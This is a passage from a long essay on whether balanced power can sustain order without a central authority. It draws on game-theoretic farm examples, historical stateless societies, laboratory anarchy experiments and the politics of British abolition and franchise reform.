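Thucydides gave a similar explanation of the Peloponnesian War. He thought its truest cause was the growth of Athenian power and the fear this aroused in Sparta. The commitment problem explains why assurances from Athens might not have been enough, though it doesn't show that Sparta was right to be afraid or that Athens meant it any harm.

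Even a steady balance can give people a reason to fight, because maintaining it uses up resources. Skaperdas (2006) contrasts war with "Armed Peace", which tends to preserve the existing situation, whereas a victory can bring rewards that compound for many years. Take the two farms at m = 0.75, where each puts 60 per cent of its resources into fighting and has an income of 20. Suppose a decisive war would leave both with nothing for a year, after which the winner would have all 100 and no need for weapons. With an even chance of winning, each farm can expect an average of 50 a year after the war. Compared with keeping the balance, it loses 20 in the first year and can expect to gain 30 in the second, which would put it ahead by 10.

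A cautious farmer might choose to stay armed rather than fight, because losing would leave his family with nothing. The winner might also face new rivals. Still, the example counts against the idea that the cost of war is always a reason for peace. The farms would save more by disarming together, but each would then have to trust the other not to rearm in secret.

### Have states balanced against the strongest?

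States are the longest-recorded case of armed parties with no common authority. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that balances of power tend to form wherever states want to survive and nobody rules over them. In his account, a state that fears the strongest power will arm itself or look for allies, and a balance will result even if every state would prefer to dominate the rest.

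Modern European history seems to support Waltz. Coalitions defeated Louis XIV's attempts at supremacy, then Napoleon's, then Hitler's. But his theory is hard to test on a case like the end of the Cold War. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States had no equal, and Waltz expected other states to restore a balance eventually. He could not say when, so almost no evidence could show that his prediction was wrong.

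William Wohlforth and colleagues ran a broader test in *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007). They studied eight international systems outside modern Europe, covering more than 2,000 years, and found that hegemonies formed regularly, which is inconsistent with a general tendency towards balance. They also concluded that when a system did stay divided, it was often not mainly because states balanced against the strongest.

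The Chinese state of Qin had six major rivals whose combined strength might have stopped it. They formed alliances against it several times, but Qin made separate deals with some members and attacked others. By 221 BC it had conquered all six. In the Mediterranean, Pergamon and Rhodes helped Rome against the kingdoms of Macedon and Antiochus III, which were nearer and seemed more threatening. This helped remove the powers that might have balanced Rome.

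These cases resemble the models. Each state would like the others to bear the burden of resisting, as each farmer would with the magistrate. Shared fear of being next protected Dora because Carl knew the order of the robberies, whereas each of Qin's neighbours could hope to be last. Conquest also provides resources for further conquest, as in Hirshleifer's formula, if the conqueror can tax and govern what it takes. A ruler who must leave half his army to hold each new province gets weaker with every victory. Wohlforth and colleagues particularly emphasized the ability to administer conquered territory.

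Eight cases are enough to refute the claim that a balance always returns. They are weaker evidence against the more modest view that balancing is common among states that are close together, well informed and bad at absorbing conquests. Eight is also too few to estimate precisely how often balances fail, and historians can dispute where one system of states ended and another began.

Strong states sometimes preserved the balance of power among themselves by sacrificing weaker ones. Between 1772 and 1795, Russia, Prussia and Austria took the whole of Poland, partly so that none of them would gain too much relative to the others. The balance among the three survived, but Poland ceased to exist as an independent state for over a century.

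### States and people

Hobbes thought that sovereigns with no ruler over them caused less misery than lawless individuals would, because each sovereign protected the work of its own subjects. Even when a state has hostile neighbours, its farmers can usually rely on the army to guard crops that they would have to guard themselves if there were no state.

In other ways individuals should find it easier than states do to balance against the strong. India has more than 100,000 times as many people as Tuvalu, and no human being is 100,000 times as strong as another. The rough equality that Hobbes described also depends partly on people having to sleep, and states don't sleep. Nuclear weapons have given a few states something like the same equality, since a country that would lose a war may still be able to destroy the winner's cities. People can also move away from a dangerous neighbour, and a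 strong man weakens with age, whereas a state can stay strong for centuries.

Natural equality lasts only as long as people fight alone with ordinary weapons. A man who can pay followers becomes as strong as all of them together, and he can leave his wealth to his children. Papazyan's families are closer to this situation than Hobbes's sleepers are. Numbers also matter. The governments of half a dozen great powers can watch one another closely, but a million individuals can't each keep track of who is gaining strength, so they would have to rely on groups to do it. People would then face the same risk of domination within those groups.

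Wohlforth's cases are therefore more relevant to relations between large armed organisations, such as Friedman's protection agencies or Proudhon's federated provinces, than to relations between neighbours who know each other well, meet every day and can refuse to help with the harvest. In a small valley, Carl would probably know if Ann and Bill were planning something, and he might defend Dora because he liked her.

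## What has happened where no central authority existed?

People have lived without a ruler in camps of 40 and in a country of several million. The closest match to Dora's valley is a nomadic hunting band, where everyone knows everyone else's business. A band usually has 30 to 50 members, perhaps half a dozen of them adult hunters. It may have a headman, but he can't give orders.

### Bands that keep their leaders down

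In *Hierarchy in the Forest*, the anthropologist Boehm (1999) thought that humans, like chimpanzees, readily form hierarchies, and that band members stay equal only by combining against anyone who starts to boss the others. He called this arrangement a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the weak jointly dominate the strong. He doubted that band members stayed equal for lack of anyone who wanted to rule.

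In societies without a central authority, people first use gossip and mockery to restrain those who try to dominate them. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, people may call a man who acts superior "Big Chief". When a Hadza man in Tanzania tried to get others to work for him, they showed him that they found it funny. If mockery fails, people can ignore a leader's orders, refuse to speak to him or leave. The Batek of Malaysia moved away from men who were too belligerent, and Geronimo's Apache followers deserted him when his plans became almost suicidal.

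A few bullies are too frightening for any of this, and the band may kill them. After a !Kung man named /Twi had killed three people, the community ambushed him in daylight and shot him with poisoned arrows until, as one of them recalled, "he looked like a porcupine". Then all the women and men stabbed his body with spears. Boehm points out that this left his relatives with no single killer to take revenge on. Other bands ask one of the bully's relatives to do the killing, which also prevents a feud. Both customs help with the problem that kept the two farmers from resisting their magistrate, which is that whoever resists alone takes most of the risk.

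Boehm thinks weapons made these equal societies possible. Among unarmed apes, the biggest male usually wins. But a Hadza hunter can use the arrows he carries for large game to kill a much stronger man who is asleep, so Hobbes's remark that the weakest can kill the strongest is true among the Hadza.

Living this way can be dangerous. The anthropologist Richard Lee counted 22 killings over about fifty years in a !Kung population of roughly 1,500. That is 29 per 100,000 people a year, several times the recent American rate. Boehm notes that nobody in a band has the authority to stop a heated quarrel, and people have killed would-be peacemakers. After one series of revenge killings, some of the !Kung brought in a man from the Tswana, a neighbouring people with chiefs, to mediate. Equality also applied more to men than to women, and the rule against bullying did not cover what happened within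 the family.

Boehm's survey can't establish how common such restraint was, because he did not sample societies systematically. He looked for any source with useful information, and had to read scores of ethnographies to find a few dozen usable reports of people restraining a leader. He thinks such reports are scarce partly because much of the restraint is subtle and colonial governments discouraged executions. That may be true, but it means his theory predicts scarce evidence. He acknowledges a case that doesn't fit, in which a powerful shaman in Greenland killed repeatedly while the rest of his band treated him with great "respect".

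Boehm's claim about prehistory is less secure. He assumes that nearly everyone lived as equals until about 12,000 years ago, and that chiefdoms became common only about 5,000 years ago. If he is right, that equality was by far the longest-lasting balance of power we know of. But recent hunting bands survived mostly in deserts, forests and the Arctic, on land farmers did not want, so they may differ from prehistoric ones. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki argued in 2022 that some people in the last Ice Age probably lived in larger, settled and unequal groups beside rich rivers and coasts. Hunter-gatherers on the Pacific coast of North America lived this way in recent centuries, storing salmon and keeping slaves.

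### The Nuer

A band can settle a quarrel by splitting up, but this is harder for cattle herders who need particular pastures. E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied one such people in southern Sudan and described them in *The Nuer* (1940). He estimated their number at about 200,000 and called their way of life "ordered anarchy".

In his account, kin groups of similar size kept one another in check by combining at different levels. For example, suppose four villages have 100 fighting men each, with A1 and A2 in one branch of a clan and B1 and B2 in another. If A1 fights A2, the other villages stay out. If A1 fights B1, then A2 joins A1 and B2 joins B1, so 200 men face 200. If outsiders attack any of the four, all 400 men defend it. Unlike Carl, who defended Dora because he feared being robbed next, a Nuer village helps its neighbour because they are kin, so it doesn't have to predict the order of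 future robberies.

The threat of a wider fight gave both sides a reason to settle. A man who had killed someone could take refuge with a "leopard-skin chief", a ritual expert who tried to persuade the families to accept compensation, ideally forty or more cattle. The chief could not force anyone to pay. According to Evans-Pritchard, people respected a Nuer's property mainly because they expected him to defend it with club and spear. The anthropologist Max Gluckman added that people had in-laws and neighbours on the other side of most feuds, and pressed their own relatives to make peace.

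The arrangement could leave a smaller group unprotected. If A1 has 200 men and A2 has 100, nobody helps A2 in a quarrel between them, because it concerns only those two groups. Evans-Pritchard described the opposing groups as balanced but did not identify anything that kept them so. Later anthropologists, including Adam Kuper, doubted that people chose sides as neatly as the scheme implies. A man might well stay out of a cousin's fight if he lived among the cousin's enemies.

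While the Nuer kept peace among themselves, they took a great deal of land from the neighbouring Dinka in the nineteenth century. Marshall Sahlins suggested in 1961 that their political system was well suited to this expansion because it let them assemble large forces quickly against outsiders. The Nuer had no central ruler for at least most of that century. The British-run government of Sudan subdued them by force in the late 1920s and set up chiefs and courts, so Evans-Pritchard, who arrived in 1930, was partly reconstructing a system that the government was already changing.

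### Iceland before the king

Medieval Iceland had laws and courts but nobody to enforce their judgments. Norse settlers founded a national assembly, the Althing, around 930. Its one paid official was the lawspeaker, who recited the law from memory. Power belonged to a few dozen chieftains, and a chieftaincy was private property that its owner could sell, lend or leave to his heirs. Every farmer had to follow some chieftain, but he could choose which one and later switch to another.

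David Friedman, whose proposed private protection agencies resemble these chieftains, described the legal system in a 1979 article. A victim, or a dead victim's family, had to bring the case themselves. If they won, the offender usually owed them money. If he refused to pay, the court could make him an outlaw, which meant that anyone could legally kill him and no one could legally shelter him.

A poor farmer might have little hope of collecting from a powerful man, but he could transfer his claim to someone with a better chance. Suppose a chieftain owes him 100 ounces of silver for an injury. The farmer has one chance in ten of collecting, so the claim is worth about 10 ounces to him. A rival chieftain has seven chances in ten and would spend 20 ounces on the case, so the claim is worth 50 to him. Any price between 10 and 50 leaves both the farmer and the rival better off, and the chieftain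 who caused the injury then faces an opponent much more likely to collect.

This partly answers the worry that private law is useless to people who can't pay for it, because the farmer's injury gives him a claim he can sell. He may still get only a small part of what he is owed, and he won't get close to a fair price unless at least one strong man is willing to oppose the offender.

Over time, fewer men held Iceland's chieftaincies. The law did not limit how many one person could own. From 1097 Icelanders also paid a church tithe, and the owners of church farms, many of them chieftains, controlled part of the money. This income did not depend on keeping followers happy. By the early thirteenth century about half a dozen families held nearly all the chieftaincies. A farmer still had the right to change chieftains, but every chieftain within reach might belong to the same family.

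The families fought one another for decades. Friedman counted about 350 killings over 52 years in a population he put at 70,000. That is about 10 per 100,000 people a year, which he noted was close to the American murder rate when he was writing. The comparison is evidence against total chaos, though deaths in battle don't measure burned farms or fear. Meanwhile King Hákon of Norway recruited leading Icelanders as his men, and between 1262 and 1264 the Icelanders accepted his rule and agreed to pay him tax in return for peace.

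Iceland went without a king for more than 300 years. Friedman's defenders blame the tithe and the Norwegian king for the end of this system, and his critics blame the sale of chieftaincies. All of these probably mattered, but with only one case, historians can't test whether the system would have lasted without the tithe. Much of the evidence for the earlier period also comes from sagas written down two or three centuries later.

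### Somalia after 1991

Somalia lost its central government when rebels overthrew the dictator Mohamed Siad Barre in 1991. *Better off stateless* (Leeson, 2007) compared living conditions in the last years of Barre's rule, 1985 to 1990, with those in 2000 to 2005, and found improvement on nearly all of 18 indicators. Life expectancy rose from 46 years to about 48, and infant deaths fell from 152 to 115 per thousand births. Literacy and school enrolment got worse.

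Leeson's argument depends on how bad Somalia's government had been. Barre's regime seized property, favoured some clans and in 1988 bombed the northern city of Hargeisa. Leeson holds that a state this predatory can leave people worse off than no state at all. He does not claim that anarchy is better than decent government, but he says Somalis did not have decent government under Barre.

His choice of years affects both sides of the comparison. Civil war began in 1988, so the "before" figures include part of a war. The "after" figures leave out the fighting and famine of 1991 and 1992, which killed an estimated 200,000 people or more. Anyone deciding whether to get rid of a bad government would want to count the harm done during the transition.

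Some of the gains might have come anyway, since medicine got cheaper and mobile phones spread through most of Africa. Powell, Ford and Nowrasteh's *Somalia after state collapse* addressed this by comparing Somalia with other African countries, both before and after 1991. It found that Somalia was still poor but its relative economic performance had improved. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison of Somalia alone, although a country recovering from dictatorship and war may grow faster than its neighbours for that reason alone. Somalis abroad were also sending home hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

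Not all of Somalia was stateless. Clan elders settled many disputes under customary law, in which a killer's relatives jointly owed compensation, much as among the Nuer. In the north-west, elders also held a series of peace conferences and by 1993 had set up a government for Somaliland, which had declared independence. National averages include Somaliland, so using them to judge anarchy credits it with progress made under a government.

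In Mogadishu, businesses and clans supported local Islamic courts that had their own militias. The courts joined together, and in 2006 they drove out the warlords and took the capital. Cowen had predicted that private protectors able to cooperate would merge into a government, and this looks like an example, though shared religion had more to do with it than the economics of networks. Ethiopia invaded in December 2006 and overthrew the courts. The courts' youth militia, al-Shabaab, began an insurgency, and a famine in 2011 killed about a quarter of a million people. A new federal government took office in 2012 but didn't control the whole country.

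These later disasters don't refute Leeson's figures for 2000 to 2005, but they suggest that about fifteen years without a national government had not produced an order that could resist a foreign army. The Nuer's order could not resist one either.

### Anarchy in the laboratory

Experiments let researchers control at least the rules, which is useful because historians can't separate the effects of statelessness from those of war, famine and foreign kings. Benjamin Powell, one of the economists who studied Somalia, and Bart Wilson (2008) ran experiments they called "Hobbesian jungles", in which players could produce, steal or defend themselves but could not talk. Smith, Skarbek and Wilson (2009) adapted the design in *Anarchy, Groups, and Conflict* to test Nozick's idea that people would form protective associations.

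Six students at a time sat at separate computers. They received between 19 and 29 units each, 144 in all, with more going to those who did better on a quiz. Each unit earned money every second unless its owner moved it into attack or defence. An attacker's chance of success was the number of his attacking units divided by the total of his attacking units and the target's defensive units. One attacking unit therefore always succeeded against an undefended player, and half the time against a player with one defensive unit. A successful attacker normally took one unit and had to wait 20 seconds before trying again. His first theft could recover the cost of arming a single unit, which made an undefended neighbour a very tempting target.

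In six sessions the players could send public messages but not form groups. In another six they could also form groups, which automatically pooled their members' defences, let members lend one another attacking units and gave them a private chat room. Each session lasted 40 minutes, though the players didn't know this in advance. The table gives the average share of units that were earning money.

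| Session | No groups | Groups allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.6% | 22.7% |
| 2 | 88.2% | 34.4% |
| 3 | 11.6% | 17.6% |
| 4 | 14.7% | 26.7% |
| 5 | 13.7% | 13.3% |
| 6 | 21.8% | 51.4% |
| Average | 35.1% | 27.7% |

Under anarchy, players wasted about 65 per cent of possible earnings without groups and 72 per cent with groups. The waste came from units that players had armed or were moving, not from theft itself, since a stolen unit could go on earning for the thief. A player with 24 units could have made about $44 if everyone had stayed peaceful, but the average player made $14.50.

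With only six sessions of each kind, the difference between the two averages could easily be due to chance. But protective associations did not bring peace by themselves, and the sessions did not move steadily towards a single dominant group, although Nozick's argument suggests they would. In two sessions, two rival groups lasted for most of the session.

In one session all six players joined the same group, and the stealing went on as before. The experiment's rules help to explain this, because a group's pooled defence did not work against its own members and so protected no one once everyone had joined. Groups also couldn't expel a thief. Nozick's associations would have rules for disputes between members, so the experiment tests his theory under harsher conditions than the theory assumes.

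Talking did not guarantee peace either. Smith and colleagues found no reliable improvement over Powell and Wilson's eight silent sessions. In all four peaceful sessions, someone kept urging the others to stop. In the most successful one, a player proposed a truce very early and suggested taking units from anyone who stayed armed. Later, one player broke the truce and stole a unit. The victim took one back, and the stealing stopped. The players then spent much of their time returning what they had stolen earlier. In another session, five players seemed to want an agreement, but the sixth would not commit to one, and no lasting truce followed.

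Groups may have made the common problem harder to see. In all six sessions without groups, somebody pointed out that everyone would earn more by disarming, but this happened in only three of the six sessions with groups. Players who could form groups also wrote "they" or "them" about ten times a session, compared with about twice in the other sessions. Smith and colleagues suspect that groups encouraged an "us-versus-them" attitude.

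### Which conditions mattered?

Four conditions recur in these cases: small numbers, the freedom to leave, weapons that make people roughly equal, and wealth that is hard to accumulate. The table covers the last three. Its entries are rough judgements, particularly for Somalia, where conditions varied by region.

| | Could people leave a bad leader? | Could the weak hurt the strong? | Could a few people build up wealth? |
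|---|---|---|---|
| Nomadic bands | Usually, by joining another band | Yes, with hunting weapons | Hardly |
| The Nuer | Sometimes, by living with other kin | Yes, with relatives' help | To some extent, in cattle |
| Iceland, early | Yes, by changing chieftain | Yes, by selling a claim | Yes, in land |
| Iceland, after about 1200 | Less and less | Less and less | Yes, in chieftaincies and tithes |
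| Somalia after 1991 | Often only as refugees | With a clan's help | Yes, in trade, ports and militias |
| The experiments | They could leave a group, where groups were allowed, but not get out of the other players' reach | Yes, with luck | Yes, by stealing |

Small numbers seem to matter less than one might expect. Six students, who could all see what the others were doing, failed to make peace in eight sessions out of twelve, while tens of thousands of Icelanders managed without a king for centuries. The Nuer and the Icelanders could live without a central authority because each person dealt mainly with a chieftain or a set of relatives, so nobody had to watch the whole population. Small numbers probably helped the bands because members could gossip about everyone and recognise a bully early, but the students had only 40 minutes together and did not know one another's names.

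The freedom to leave has better support, since Boehm found people deserting leaders on several continents. But the claim that a balance collapses when people lose this freedom rests largely on Iceland. Leaving also works only if there is somewhere else to go. An Inuit hunter could die if no band would accept him, so his band had far more power over him than he had over it.

The evidence about wealth is also fairly broad. The anthropologist James Woodburn argued in *Egalitarian Societies* (1982) that people who eat food within a day or two of finding it tend to be equal, while people who store food or own herds tend not to be. Boehm likewise found the dislike of hierarchy in every nomadic band he studied, but not in every settled group of hunter-gatherers. The Yokuts of California, an intermediate case, were largely settled and had hereditary chiefs, but when a chief became too self-important,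 people turned to a different one. When people settle, they usually start storing food at about the same time as it becomes harder for them to leave, so anthropologists can't easily tell which change undermines equality more.

Equal weapons may be the weakest protection of the four once people can accumulate wealth. Boehm's argument about early weapons is mostly an inference, because wooden spears rot. In Somalia, rifles were cheap enough that a great many men had one, which should have made them as dangerous to one another as Hadza hunters are. But a warlord who collected fees at a port or airstrip could pay hundreds of riflemen, and a farmer with one rifle could do little against them.

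## Do moral conviction and balanced power need each other?

A Somali farmer with one rifle couldn't make a warlord give anything up. But strong groups have sometimes given up large advantages without losing a war. Britain's Parliament banned the country's slave trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to free the slaves in its colonies. In several European countries, men who could vote extended that right to other men. If only power restrains the strong, we would expect them to give up only what others can force from them, whereas if conviction is enough, they would abandon a practice once they believed it was wrong.

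### What Britain gave up

Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried about half of the enslaved people taken across the Atlantic. British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805, but only 15 per cent by 1850. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimated that about 5,000 British people died in Britain's sixty-year campaign against the slave trade, mostly from disease, and that the campaign cost an average of 1.78 per cent of national income a year. Norway, the most generous donor of foreign aid in the late twentieth century, gave about 1 per cent of its national income.

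| Source of loss | Yearly average, as a share of national income |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Higher sugar prices | 0.24% |
| Loss of business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Navy, diplomacy and courts | 0.05% |

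These entries add up to 1.95 per cent, not 1.78. The difference equals the entry for exports to West Africa, which Kaufmann and Pape may already have counted under the slave trade. Most of the total is business that Britain gave up while other countries carried on, so the total depends on how much of that business Britain would otherwise have kept. But even half of 1.78 per cent would be a lot to pay for other people's freedom.

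### A minority that both parties needed

According to Kaufmann and Pape, most Britons thought slavery immoral by the mid-eighteenth century but did almost nothing about it until the 1780s. A historian of abolition interviewed in Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change* describes a similar gap between holding a value and feeling compelled to act on it.

The people who did feel compelled were mostly Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England. They saw slavery as part of the same corruption as aristocratic rule and the privileges of the established Church, and many believed that God would punish England for it. They recognised Africans as fellow children of God, but Kaufmann and Pape think the Dissenters accepted such high costs mainly to save their own country.

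The three largest Dissenting sects made up only about 3.5 per cent of adults in 1807. They won abolition through what Kaufmann and Pape call a "saintly logroll". In an ordinary logroll, politicians trade votes on one another's favourite measures. The abolitionists agreed on little except slavery, so they had no other votes to trade. But both main parties wanted credit for supporting a popular moral cause, and conservatives found abolition easier to concede than parliamentary reform.

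After the Reform Act of 1832, Dissenters made up about 21 per cent of the electorate. In the elections from 1835 to 1857, the gap between the two main parties ranged from 4 to 16 per cent of the vote. If one Dissenter in five had switched parties, the gap would have changed by about 8 points. When the Whig government tried in 1841 to end the duties that kept out foreign sugar, much of it grown by slaves, thirty-three of its own MPs deserted it and the government fell.

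Conviction therefore explains what the Dissenters wanted, and the close balance between the parties helps to explain why they got it. Power also affected whom Britain forced to comply, which fits the Athenian envoys' argument at Melos that the strong do what they can and the weak must accept it. In 1850 Britain fought a short undeclared war against Brazil, which then began to enforce its ban on importing slaves. But Britain backed down in 1841 over searching ships that flew the American flag, and in 1858 it withdrew its patrols from Cuban waters after the United States objected.

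The naval patrols are perhaps the best evidence that conviction mattered, since the Africans on the slave ships couldn't threaten Britain. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that the patrols used over 14 per cent of the Royal Navy's fleet at their peak. It also describes a study by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who found that ideology best explained how MPs voted on whether to end the patrols.

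### Self-interest and slave revolts

The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain abolished slavery because the sugar colonies were declining. Kaufmann and Pape regard this theory as discredited, and sugar production had reached a new high in 1805. A more plausible economic explanation is that the people gaining power lost little from abolition.

*Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) followed more than 9,000 parishes over time and found that industrialising parishes sent Parliament more petitions against slavery. Because the study tracked the same parishes, permanent differences between places can't explain this. But the petitions don't show whether manufacturers acted on principle or simply had little to lose.

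MPs' votes on abolition in 1833 help to separate the influence of values from that of interests. About 30 per cent of MPs with merchant interests had links to slave ownership, compared with 7 per cent of titled MPs and only one manufacturer. Yet merchants opposed abolition less strongly, and the nobility more strongly, than we would expect if money alone had decided the votes. Manufacturers also spoke more about harm and fairness, even when the subject wasn't slavery. Figueroa and Fouka conclude that both values and interests mattered.

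Enslaved people put pressure on their owners too. Understanding Slavery's *Bussa and Christmas Rebellions* describes a rising in Jamaica in 1831–32. The authorities hanged its leader, Samuel Sharpe, and executed more than 300 other rebels. A week after Sharpe's death, Parliament appointed a committee to consider abolition. But Parliament was also about to pass the Reform Act, so we can't tell from the timing alone whether the rising or the Act mattered more.

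Leon-Ablan (2024), in *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire*, avoids this problem by comparing constituencies. Reform affected the whole country, but only some constituencies had many residents who owned slaves in the colonies that had revolted. MPs for those constituencies were more likely to vote for abolition. Leon-Ablan argues that revolts lowered the value of slaves and so made owners more willing to accept compensation. An owner who expected to make £5,000 from the people he held would refuse £3,000 to free them, but he might accept it if a revolt cut his expected earnings to £2,500.

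This comparison can't measure any effect the revolts had everywhere, such as public disgust at the planters' reprisals. Revolts could also set abolition back. According to Blackburn, in *Gunboat Abolitionism*, the huge rising in Saint-Domingue (now Haiti) and panic about French radicals helped halt reform in Britain for a time.

The demand for abolition was largely moral, but its terms depended on who had power. Parliament paid slave owners £20 million, about 5 per cent of a year's national income, and paid the enslaved people nothing. Most abolitionist leaders objected to compensating the owners because they believed nobody could legitimately own a person, but the upper classes still dominated Parliament and wanted to protect property.

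### Fear and the vote

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), Acemoglu and Robinson argued that elites shared the vote to avoid revolution. Paying the poor would not have been enough, they argued, because the poor are only occasionally organised enough to revolt, and the rich have no reason to keep paying once the danger has passed.

Suppose a revolution would bring the poor 200 over ten years. The rich can pay them up to 50 a year, but will do so only in years of unrest. If there is unrest now and it returns on average one year in five, the poor can expect 50 this year and 10 in each of the next nine, or 140 in total, so they would gain more by revolting. If they get the vote and use it to tax the rich 25 every year, they receive 250 and have no reason to revolt. If unrest came every other year on average, they could expect 275 without the vote, so the rich could keep the peace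 by paying. Acemoglu and Robinson thought this helped explain why Germany's well-organised workers got a welfare state before they got a democratic government.

Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested the theory in *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014). They found that European governments were more likely to extend the vote when there was revolutionary activity in neighbouring countries. Foreign unrest doesn't depend on a country's own politics, so looking at it helps to separate the effect of a revolutionary threat from that of domestic trends such as growing wealth. It is less good at separating fear of revolution from sympathy with it, because news of a revolution can also win people over to its ideals.

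For *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution* (2015), Aidt and Raphaël Franck counted the Swing riots, a wave of protests in which farm labourers smashed threshing machines, within ten kilometres of each English constituency. Constituencies with more riots nearby elected more supporters of reform in 1831. Comparing constituencies separates the effect of local violence from that of the national mood, but it doesn't show whether the riots moved voters through fear, sympathy or both.

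In a 2019 article, Aidt and Franck studied how MPs voted in March 1831, when an early version of the reform bill survived by 302 votes to 301. They found that peaceful agitation and public support mattered a good deal. The expectation that their area would gain seats also influenced some MPs, and violence in towns had some influence, but violence in the countryside did not. With a majority of one, any of these influences could have decided the vote.

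In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004), Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico offered an explanation that doesn't depend on fear of unrest. Suppose ten rich people are the only voters and pay 100 in total taxes, enough to build a sewer worth 12 to each person in town. A candidate can instead win by promising about 17 to each of six voters and nothing to the other four. A rich voter who doesn't know whether he will be among the six can expect 10 on average, less than the sewer is worth to him. If a hundred people can vote, the same money would give a bare majority only about 2 each, so a candidate does better to promise the sewer. The rich can therefore gain by sharing the vote.

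This fits the growth of spending on public works in Victorian towns. But that spending came after reform and doesn't show why MPs voted for it. If the elite had conceded reform out of fear, towns could still have ended up with better sewers. None of these studies separates moral conviction from other motives either, since an MP who responds to a peaceful petition may be persuaded, frightened or trying to keep his seat.

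### Does power distort moral judgement?

Bakunin thought that commanding others makes people overrate themselves. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives a fuller account of how power affects moral judgement. She argues that people with unaccountable power easily confuse what they want with what is right, often without noticing. Tam sets out her account and then criticises it in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress*.

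One of her examples is the French philosopher Condorcet, who believed in universal human rights and opposed slavery, but wanted emancipation to be gradual. He imagined that slaves freed at once would form mobs and take revenge. He also imagined that former masters, some of whom had raped and murdered slaves, could teach the people they had enslaved to use freedom responsibly. Condorcet already had the right principle, but he was isolated from the people who could have corrected his factual beliefs.

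White abolitionists made a similar mistake after emancipation. When freed people refused to work long hours on plantations, many abolitionists called them lazy. The freed people were growing food for their families and trying to be their own bosses, which the same abolitionists admired in white people.

Anderson concludes that resistance from below can correct beliefs as well as conduct. Powerful people start to listen when they can no longer simply get their way, and people who organise a boycott or fight in a war show abilities that others said they lacked. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, argues that when everyone affected can help shape and interpret a social experiment, they are more likely to correct systematic moral biases. If she is right, even someone who cares only about finding the correct moral answer has a reason to want power spread widely.

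But people may also change their stated views only because they have lost. Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, proposes judging such a change by the process that produced it. If people changed their norms because they had reduced a bias or tried a new way of living, we have some reason to think the new norms are better. This test does not assume which norms are better, though the losing side may deny that it was biased.

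Tam objects that the British campaign against the slave trade doesn't fit Anderson's account. Most of the campaigners were white Britons, and enslaved people couldn't take part as equals, although former slaves such as Olaudah Equiano made important contributions. Tam also argues that the public already knew slavery was wrong but tolerated it because of a shared idea of national honour, which the abolitionists had to change.

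Tam is probably right that most of the public didn't need to learn that slavery was wrong. But they still had to decide how soon to end it and what the freed people were owed, and on those questions Anderson's account is more convincing. With no enslaved person in Parliament, MPs decided to compensate the owners and make the freed people keep working for those owners for several years as "apprentices". Parliament ended apprenticeship early, in 1838, after the apprentices resisted coerced work and abolitionists organised another round of petitions.

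### A truce or a shared principle?

Rawls's main example of a modus vivendi was toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Each side thought rulers should uphold the true faith and suppress heresy, and would have stopped tolerating the other if it had become strong enough to win.

Rawls hoped instead for an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles for their own moral reasons. His test of such a consensus was whether it would survive a shift in power. A Protestant might support freedom of worship because forced faith is worthless, a utilitarian because persecution causes misery, and a Kantian because people should direct their own lives. None of them would have a reason to abandon that freedom if their group became the majority.

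The American compromises over slavery failed that test. In 1820 Congress agreed to admit Missouri as a slave state and Maine as a free one, to keep the two sides equal in the Senate. California's admission in 1850 gave the free states a majority there. Abraham Lincoln then won the presidency in 1860 without carrying a single slave state, and seven of them left the Union before he took office. While the compromises lasted, they kept the peace between white Americans by letting slavery continue, and enslaved people had no part in making them.

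The political philosopher John Gray argued in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000) that deep disagreement allows only a modus vivendi. He thought there are many good ways to live, that nobody can rank them all on one scale, and that people disagree about justice as deeply as about religion. Even people who value liberty will disagree when one liberty conflicts with another, for example when free speech lets some people abuse a minority. But nearly every way of life needs peace, so people with different values still have reason to build common institutions.

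Gray didn't accept every truce. He ruled out regimes that practise slavery, torture or genocide, because these prevent people from living well by almost any standard. This answers the worry about the American compromises, but only by relying on a moral minimum that the slave states would have rejected.

Rawls also thought that peace could begin as a modus vivendi. People who accept toleration because they are tired of fighting may come to value it, and their children may grow up thinking it fair. Catholics and Protestants in Germany no longer prepare for war when one church gains members, so toleration there has outlasted the military stalemate that helped produce it. But religion has also become less important to many Germans, so a change of principle may not fully explain why toleration has lasted.

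### Paying together for what everyone values a little

Moorhouse and MacAskill hoped that partial moral agreement combined with trade might be enough for a good future. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a kind of trade that needs very little agreement. A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, such as less poverty in distant countries, but that few would pay for alone. Forethought is mainly interested in a distant future in which people own galaxies, but the same reasoning applies to a village.

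Suppose a hundred households have £1,000 each, and each values a pound spent on caring for people like Sesha as much as 2p spent on itself. A household that gives £100 alone loses £100 and gets something it values at £2. If all hundred give £100, they raise £10,000, which each household values at £200, so each is £100 better off.

Joint giving is worthwhile if the number of households multiplied by the value each puts on a pound of care is more than £1. The table shows what happens when different numbers of households share the same £100,000.

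| Households with equal shares | Value to each household if every household gives £1 | Do they gain by giving together? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £0.02 | No |
| 10 | £0.20 | No |
| 50 | £1.00 | They break even |
| 100 | £2.00 | Yes |

A single rich household would spend everything on itself, while a hundred equally selfish households would gain by giving everything they had to the common cause. This is why Forethought tentatively favours spreading power widely.

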